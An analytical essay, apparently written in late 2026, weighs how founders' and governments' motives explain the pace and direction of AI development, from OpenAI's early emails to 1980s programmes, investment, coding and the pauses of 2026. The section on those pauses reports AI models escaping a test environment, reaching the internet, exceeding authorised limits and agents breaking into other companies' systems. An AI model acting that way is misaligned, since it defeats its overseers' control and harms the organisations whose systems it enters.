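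Fear of another person's power can lead to the same conduct as a love of power. Musk might have demanded control because he wanted to rule or because he trusted nobody else to keep AGI away from Google, and he would have asked for much the same terms in either case. Hobbes made this point about people who cannot feel secure without acquiring more power. A forecaster therefore often doesn't need to know which motive is at work. Either motive would lead people who say AGI is too dangerous for a single owner to start rival projects and then quarrel over who runs them.

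OpenAI's later accounts make Musk look worse. The company says he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These claims come from his opponents in court. In its 2024 post, OpenAI introduces Musk's email of 13 September by quoting his remark about initial control but leaves out the words that follow it, although it prints the full email underneath.

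Altman testified that he did not think one person should control AGI and did not believe Musk's promise to give up control, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman's own career suggests that someone who sincerely opposes one-man control can still end up with more of it than he says anyone should have. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. In a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, he admitted that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a kind of governance failure.

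### What heads of state have said

Politicians speak more bluntly about AI and power. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world, though he added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. A few days later Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In 2018 Xi Jinping told China's Politburo that AI was a strategic technology in a new industrial revolution. In September 2026 Donald Trump made a claim similar to Putin's, that whoever wins AI wins outright.

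Such remarks are poor evidence of private motives, because a leader who talks about winning may be trying to raise money, impress voters or worry a rival. By themselves, they are also poor predictors of success in AI. Putin's statement was the most ambitious of the three, but Russia has not produced a leading AI company since, while the United States and China, with far more money and engineers, have produced several.

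Rulers still want long life. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. They were making small talk on the way to a parade, and neither connected the subject with AI. But because they did not know the public was listening, the conversation is better evidence of a personal interest than anything they have said in a speech.

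### Long life

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the fullest case for AI as a way to lengthen life. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks this could prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He accepts that experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the AI is. He also writes about power, and wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of their rivals in AI.

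Amodei has a personal reason to care about the speed of progress. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father died of a rare disease in 2006. Within about four years, researchers found a treatment that raised the cure rate from about 50 per cent to 95 per cent. He told the story to explain why he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down.

Amodei's career change deserves more weight than his interview, which is also good publicity for an AI company. He says his father's illness led him to move from theoretical physics to biology, and he made that move long before he had a company to promote. His story also differs from Bostrom's model, in which people hurry to save themselves. Someone who has lost a parent may want faster medicine for everybody else, even when he is young and healthy.

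Hassabis has similar ambitions. DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and in April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. He has also worked towards these goals. His team built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. AlphaFold is a scientific achievement as well as a medical tool, so it does not show that he cares more about medicine than about discovery.

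MIT Technology Review reported in March 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. The investment is consistent with wanting a longer life and shows that he takes the goal seriously, but it does not show that this is why he runs OpenAI. He put about twice as much into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and he could make money from both.

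In the private emails from 2015 to 2018 that OpenAI published in 2024, the founders often discuss Google, computing power, money and control, but not curing disease or slowing ageing. By 2026 Brockman was telling the jury about a partnership to speed up research on Alzheimer's disease, and a company page attacking Musk's lawsuits described the non-profit OpenAI Foundation as focused on areas such as curing diseases.

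The founders may have adopted medicine later, as a more attractive reason for building AI. Or lawyers may have selected papers about money and control because the lawsuit was about those subjects, and left out any about cancer. The second explanation is a serious possibility, so the lack of any mention of long life in these emails is only weak evidence that it did not matter to their writers.

### Curiosity, prestige and safety

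Some researchers work on AI simply to find out whether they can build it. In 2015 The New Yorker reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had told Bostrom he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. His answer is unusually convincing because it did him no credit. Sutskever's emails show some of the same excitement. In July 2017 he compared AI researchers who needed faster computers to physicists who could work out the universe if they had a large enough particle accelerator.

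The notes also express a desire for prestige, sometimes rather childishly. After a discussion with Musk about raising money, Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him". In December 2018, Musk told Altman and the others that OpenAI reminded him of Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he thought was hopelessly behind SpaceX and kept going because of Bezos's ego.

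The founders also wrote about safety in private. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He made both points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. Brockman probably cared about safety, but he had also noticed that a reputation for caring about it was useful for recruiting staff and influencing governments.

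Surveys might show how common each motive is, but few have asked about motives directly. Seth Baum (2017) identified 45 projects around the world that were trying to build AGI, and found that most gave their goal as helping humanity or advancing knowledge. His figures rely on what organisations said about themselves, so they have the same weaknesses as launch announcements. The figures also predate AI's growth into a large business.

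The best-known survey of individual researchers covers their forecasts rather than their motives. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of them presumably went on working in AI. They may think their own work makes no difference to the danger, or makes AI safer, or they may want the benefits enough to accept the risk. To find out, somebody would have to ask them directly about their motives, as Sauermann and Cohen did with industrial scientists.

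### Whether decisions matched the words

The table compares some early statements with later events.

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Announcement: OpenAI has no obligation to make a profit | It set up a for-profit company in March 2019 |
| January 2016 | Sutskever, privately: share less as AI gets closer | It kept the size and training data of its GPT-4 model secret in 2023 |
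| July 2017 | Brockman, privately: a for-profit business from 2018 | The company came about a year later than he had planned |
| January 2018 | Brockman, privately: "Try our best to remain a non-profit" | It set up the company 14 months later |

The private emails of 2016 and 2017 were a better guide to OpenAI's later conduct than the announcement alone. But private statements could mislead too. Brockman may have meant what he told Musk in January 2018, or he may have been saying what a major donor wanted to hear. Altman had also assured Musk, in September 2017, that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Less than seven weeks later, according to Brockman's notes, Altman told his colleagues that if the non-profit would not make them happy, they should work out how to set up a b-corp.

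OpenAI explains the change by the cost of computing power. Altman testified that OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2, where its software beat top human players in August 2017, had made the founders realise how much money they would need. His account may be slightly too neat, since Brockman was already telling Musk in July, before the Dota 2 win, that they needed a for-profit business. Still, the cost of computing was a real concern at the time. In June 2017 Sutskever had asked for ten times as many specialised chips within one or two months.

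The shortage of money was less urgent than the founders' talk of billions suggests. Brockman noted that November that they needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not speed them up at that point. But they expected to need about $10 billion eventually, and donors had been disappointing. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash, and that other famous supporters had given nothing. Two months later Brockman reported that the people he was approaching were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing.

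This is fairly good evidence that the desire for wealth brings in resources, whatever the founders wanted for themselves. Rich people who liked the idea of safe AI gave modestly, but many more were ready to invest if they could expect a return. An idealist who needed billions of dollars would have had the same incentive to set up a company as a founder who wanted to be a billionaire. But investors' demands do not explain why Brockman received such a large stake, since OpenAI could have promised investors a return and still paid its founders less.

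The founders were much less successful at predicting speed. In July 2017 Sutskever expected that within three years there would be convincing chatbots, AI would consistently win programming competitions and prove an unsolved theorem, and engineers would have completely solved robotics. The first three arrived years later than he expected, and robots still struggle with ordinary housework. Musk was even further off in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant beside Google at 0 per cent. Both men knew what OpenAI's founders wanted far better than an outsider could, but this did not stop Sutskever from being too optimistic about the technology or Musk from being too pessimistic about the company.

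## How AI has developed, compared with what the motives predict

Strong desires were not enough to bring rapid progress in AI in the 1980s. Japan wanted to lead the world's computer industry, the United States wanted to stay ahead of both Japan and the Soviet Union, and both governments paid for large programmes to build intelligent machines.

### The programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to develop computers that reasoned by logic over ten years. Machines of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences a second, and the planners wanted at least 100 million. They also wanted a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy. The government spent about ¥54 billion, or some $400 million.

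The project built computers that split a problem between hundreds of processors, and it roughly met the lower of its speed targets. But ordinary computers were improving so fast that few people wanted a special machine for logic, and the intelligent programs fell far short of the plan. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Japan's plan alarmed the Americans. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle-management system. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a test road near Denver at around 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows could confuse it, and DARPA soon dropped the project. AI research did give the armed forces a program that planned transport for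 the Gulf War of 1991. Officials said it had saved more than DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years, but even if they were right, a good scheduling program was far from the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

Both programmes had money, rivalry and a clear military or commercial purpose, and both missed their main goals. The breakthrough that eventually came cost far less than either programme, which weakens the objection that their budgets were too small. The objection is still serious, because after inflation DARPA's billion dollars is about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now invest in thirty hours.

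### Photographs and video-game chips

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest for programs that identify objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses about a photograph. Theirs missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Sutskever later helped to found OpenAI.

The Toronto program was a neural network, and its basic training method had been widely known since 1986. In the late 1980s, DARPA supported work on a small neural network that learned to steer a van. Researchers therefore had much of the right idea while the big programmes were still running, but they lacked the data and computing power to show how well it could work.

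The contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, which people had put online for their own reasons and paid workers had labelled. The computing power came from two Nvidia graphics cards, which were made for video games and cost about $500 each. To draw a scene, a graphics chip does the same simple arithmetic for a huge number of points at once, and a neural network needs much the same kind of arithmetic.

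A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer at the start of the 1980s, cost about $8 million and could do at most 160 million calculations a second. One of the graphics cards could do about 1.6 trillion, although less precise ones, so it was about 10,000 times as fast. The Toronto team trained their network for five or six days on two cards. A Cray-1 would have needed

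5.5 days × 2 × 10,000 = 110,000 days, or about 300 years.

If DARPA had spent its entire billion dollars on 125 of these machines, the training would still have taken more than two years, even with the work divided perfectly among them. The money would have paid for only one experiment, and researchers usually need many attempts to succeed.

Money could therefore have sped up AI in the 1980s only at enormous expense, and only if somebody had known what to buy. The chips became cheap because millions of people wanted better-looking video games. The desire for wealth helped, since Nvidia wanted to sell to them, but a forecaster who looked for the people keenest to build thinking machines would have overlooked the gamers.

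### The present pace

Spending has grown much larger since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The total passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and the companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

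In dollars, AI has attracted more money than any other new technology, including railways, as Reuters' *AI oligarchs race to transform the world before their money runs out* (2026) reports. But $730 billion is only about 2.3 per cent of the roughly $32 trillion American economy, while British railway investment reached 7.3 per cent of GDP in 1847. The comparison is loose, because the $730 billion excludes AI investment by many other companies and includes Amazon's spending on warehouses.

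Revenue has grown even faster than spending, at least at Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it took in $33.24 billion.

Anthropic's growth may be slowing. Its revenue rose by about 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but by only 47 per cent in the third, to $16.96 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It has also made commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

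METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what they can do by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. In METR's 2026 figures, this time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR tested in March 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four to five months.

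The tasks mostly involve software and have clear right answers, so they resemble only part of what people do at work. An assistant that fails half the time is also of little use for many jobs. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, which limits the measure's use for the most capable systems.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into a single index, on which the best system scored 125.8 in March 2023 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch finds that the best score has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, although spending rose steeply over the same period. This looks like the history of computer chips, where keeping up a steady pace of improvement took more and more researchers. But a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of usefulness, so the gains in usefulness could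 be growing or shrinking even as the score rises steadily. Much of the spending also goes on serving customers, or on data centres that will not be ready for a year or more.

Someone who knew that people want wealth could have correctly predicted a rush of investment once AI began to earn money, but not when the rush would start. Investors wanted to be rich in 2005 too, but they began to spend this heavily only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and they could see a product that worked.

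The supply of chips and buildings also explains some of the pace. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut did not reflect a lack of money or ambition. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic named its inability to get enough computing power among its major risks.

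The desire for wealth can also slow the race. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost $900 billion in market value in one day in late October, after they announced their results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the loss to worries about AI spending. Even these companies can no longer pay for all of that spending out of profits. They and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would take in. If lenders and shareholders refused to cover that gap for fear of losing money, AI development would slow down.

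### Why code came first

Judging by wages alone, a company that wanted the largest possible share of the world's wages would seem to have at least as much reason to start with nurses as with programmers. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, America had about 3.2 million registered nurses in 2023, who together earned roughly $300 billion. Its 1.7 million software developers earned about $230 billion. The comparison is rough because many other jobs also involve some programming.

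Yet the AI companies have made their money from code. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an early focus on coding took Anthropic to the front of the race and brought it a steady stream of business customers. Much of its growth comes from businesses that use its AI, Claude, to write software and do office work (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) puts the annual revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at $2.5 billion and rising, and its share of the business coding market at 54 per cent.

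Feasibility explains this choice better than the size of the reward. Programmers work in text, the internet has an enormous amount of code to learn from, and a computer can check within seconds whether a program runs. A nurse, by contrast, has to lift patients, notice when somebody looks worse than yesterday and answer for the consequences. The drug companies that preferred short cancer trials made a similar choice, because those trials could show results soonest.

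The way customers pay adds to the pressure for quick results. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid based on how much they used Claude. Many of these customers can leave as soon as a rival does the job better, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether anybody uses it or not. It therefore has a strong incentive to improve what people already buy.

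AI companies also write a lot of code themselves, so a company that wanted superintelligence for any purpose, including medicine, might start with programming to speed up its own research. The focus on code therefore fits a desire for quick sales and a desire for faster AI equally well. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. That is weaker evidence of faster research than it sounds, because a company can produce far more code without making discoveries much faster.

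### Military and cyber uses

If the desire for power had driven AI's development, we would expect armed forces to have been the main customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these are worth at most $800 million, and Anthropic alone now earns more than that from its other customers in a week. Secret programmes may be much larger, and the Pentagon also buys AI inside drones and other weapons. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, which is under 2 per cent of what the four big technology companies are investing this year.

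Governments have pursued power mostly by trying to control what private companies build and sell. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, as the power motive predicts. But it also licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that cared only about keeping its rival weak would presumably refuse these sales. The most likely reason the United States allows them is that Nvidia wants to sell.

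The Pentagon has also quarrelled with Anthropic, one of America's best AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company refused to remove safeguards from its AI and that the Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk. That designation does little to help America beat China. It makes more sense if officials wanted control over the companies as well as an advantage over foreign rivals. Anthropic, for its part, refused what a powerful customer wanted, although it could afford to lose that customer.

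Cyber weapons show that a motive can be a poor predictor of where an ability comes from. An AI that can find a mistake in a program to fix it can also find one to break in, so companies that trained their systems to write software also gave them hacking skills. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios. Experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power.

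OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, while its AI agents were testing the company's defences. Most of the money that produced AI's ability to find such flaws came from businesses that wanted cheaper software, although intelligence agencies and armed forces want it too. AI companies have not simply sold this ability to the highest bidder. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model to selected partners, who used it to find and close security holes, before considering a wider release.

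### Biology and longer lives

Rich people have invested heavily in research on ageing. Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion, an unusually large sum for a new biotechnology company. Longevity.Technology, a trade publication, counted about $8.5 billion of investment in longevity companies in 2024, more than twice as much as the year before. But Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big technology companies spent about $250 billion on capital investment that year, nearly thirty times as much.

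People spend a great deal on staying alive. Drug companies worldwide spend something like $300 billion a year on research, and health care accounts for about a tenth of the world's output. But if the wish for long life were the strongest of the three motives, AI companies should have put most of their effort into medicine, and they have not.

Testing a drug takes years, even when AI helps to find it quickly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug. Tests in people began in 2021. In 2025 Insilico published a trial with 71 patients, in which those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks and those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and the drug still needed larger ones. While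 Insilico was testing the drug, Anthropic grew from its founding to billions of dollars in revenue.

The heads of AI companies can answer that working on coding first is the fastest way to advance medicine. A general AI that covers its own costs could later do the work of thousands of biologists, and a company that began with biology might never have been able to afford one. Amodei may well see the business this way. He talked about his father's illness again on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

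This answer fits almost any behaviour, since a company that cared nothing for medicine would also begin with whatever sold best. The two kinds of company should differ once they are rich, when one that wanted longer lives would give a growing share of its computing power to biology even where coding paid better. So far, AI companies have put their effort into what sells soonest. Outsiders cannot yet check whether biology's share is growing, because the companies do not regularly publish how they divide their computing power between subjects.

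### The pauses of 2026

The race models suggest that a company will seldom slow down alone, and Anthropic's behavior in February 2026 fit that prediction. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its systems' capabilities. Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. After that, however, the two leading companies held back several times.

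| When | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
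| November | Anthropic | Put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Its safeguards were not yet good enough |

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses well. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then moved resources from frontier training to safety. It used its September pause to tighten security and block internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has selfish reasons to pause, including lawsuits, angry customers and the threat of regulation.

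Commercial motives can also explain the shelved release. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and few would pay for an agent that took unauthorised actions. Accidents that harm customers also discourage sellers, so holding back a product that might cause them is much easier than giving up one that harms only strangers.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company would extend it in January if it was not satisfied. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It had told investors that it needed new models to attract customers and increase revenue, so it expected a delay to cost it money.

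If abilities double every four to five months, a complete stop of six weeks would leave the time horizon of a company's models about a fifth shorter on any given date than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic probably lost less than that, because its smaller research projects continued. It could also use the idle chips to serve paying customers while computing power was scarce.

Its reasons were also mixed. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it had delayed the first training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, and this was probably the same delay. By guarding its most valuable property, the company protects its wealth, even if it also keeps a dangerous system away from criminals.

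Investors did not seem to mind the delay. They bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, after the company had disclosed the delay and described its risks over 94 pages of its prospectus, and the price rose by more than a third on the first day. They may have thought that caution was good for business, or that the delay was too short to matter. Their power to object is limited, since the seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. This arrangement allows Anthropic to put safety before profit, but it also leaves a great deal to the judgement of a few people.

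These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes all restraint impossible, but the longest lasted only weeks. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). No company has tried to delay its own work by a year while others continued.

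### Companies that ask for limits

People who build AI have explained why they do not stop for longer. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. This is what people would ask for in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it could be sure the others would too.

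Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. He wants Congress to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, as well as before releasing it, and to give independent inspectors the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

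David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. He argued that large laboratories could easily afford to comply, unlike makers of small, specialised models. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that wanted only wealth might well ask for rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

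But some of the proposals would hurt the leading companies most. The waiting period would mainly affect companies that use their newest models to build better ones, and a power to block releases would threaten the products Anthropic depends on. Sacks's objection is strongest against audits and paperwork for small models, but Congress could exempt those models. If the large companies opposed that exemption without a good safety reason, that would suggest he was right about them.

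The blogger thezvi makes nearly the opposite complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's precautions are still badly inadequate, and that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, it encourages others to race too. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, but says that at other times it does not. Its conduct in 2026 supports both points. In February it weakened its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model.

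### What governments have done

The American government has so far left the companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. At the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, formally demanded information from Anthropic. The demand could eventually lead to changes in how the company tests or releases its models.

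Trump's position is close to what the power motive predicts. He has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, the word his administration now uses for AI in general. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI almost completely good but said people had to be careful with it. Some members of Congress want much more regulation. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

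Despite their rivalry, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

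Neither government put that agreement in a written statement, and VOA mentions no way of checking it. It also requires little beyond what a sensible general would want anyway, since an army is in danger from weapons it cannot control. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments can make such agreements and still race as hard as before.

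The warning channel might be more useful. During the missile gap each side had to guess what the other was doing, and the Americans guessed badly. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory and attacked the other country's computers, a call from the government responsible could stop the accident from looking like an act of war. The channel would not slow AI down, and a country that thought it was about to win could still keep quiet.
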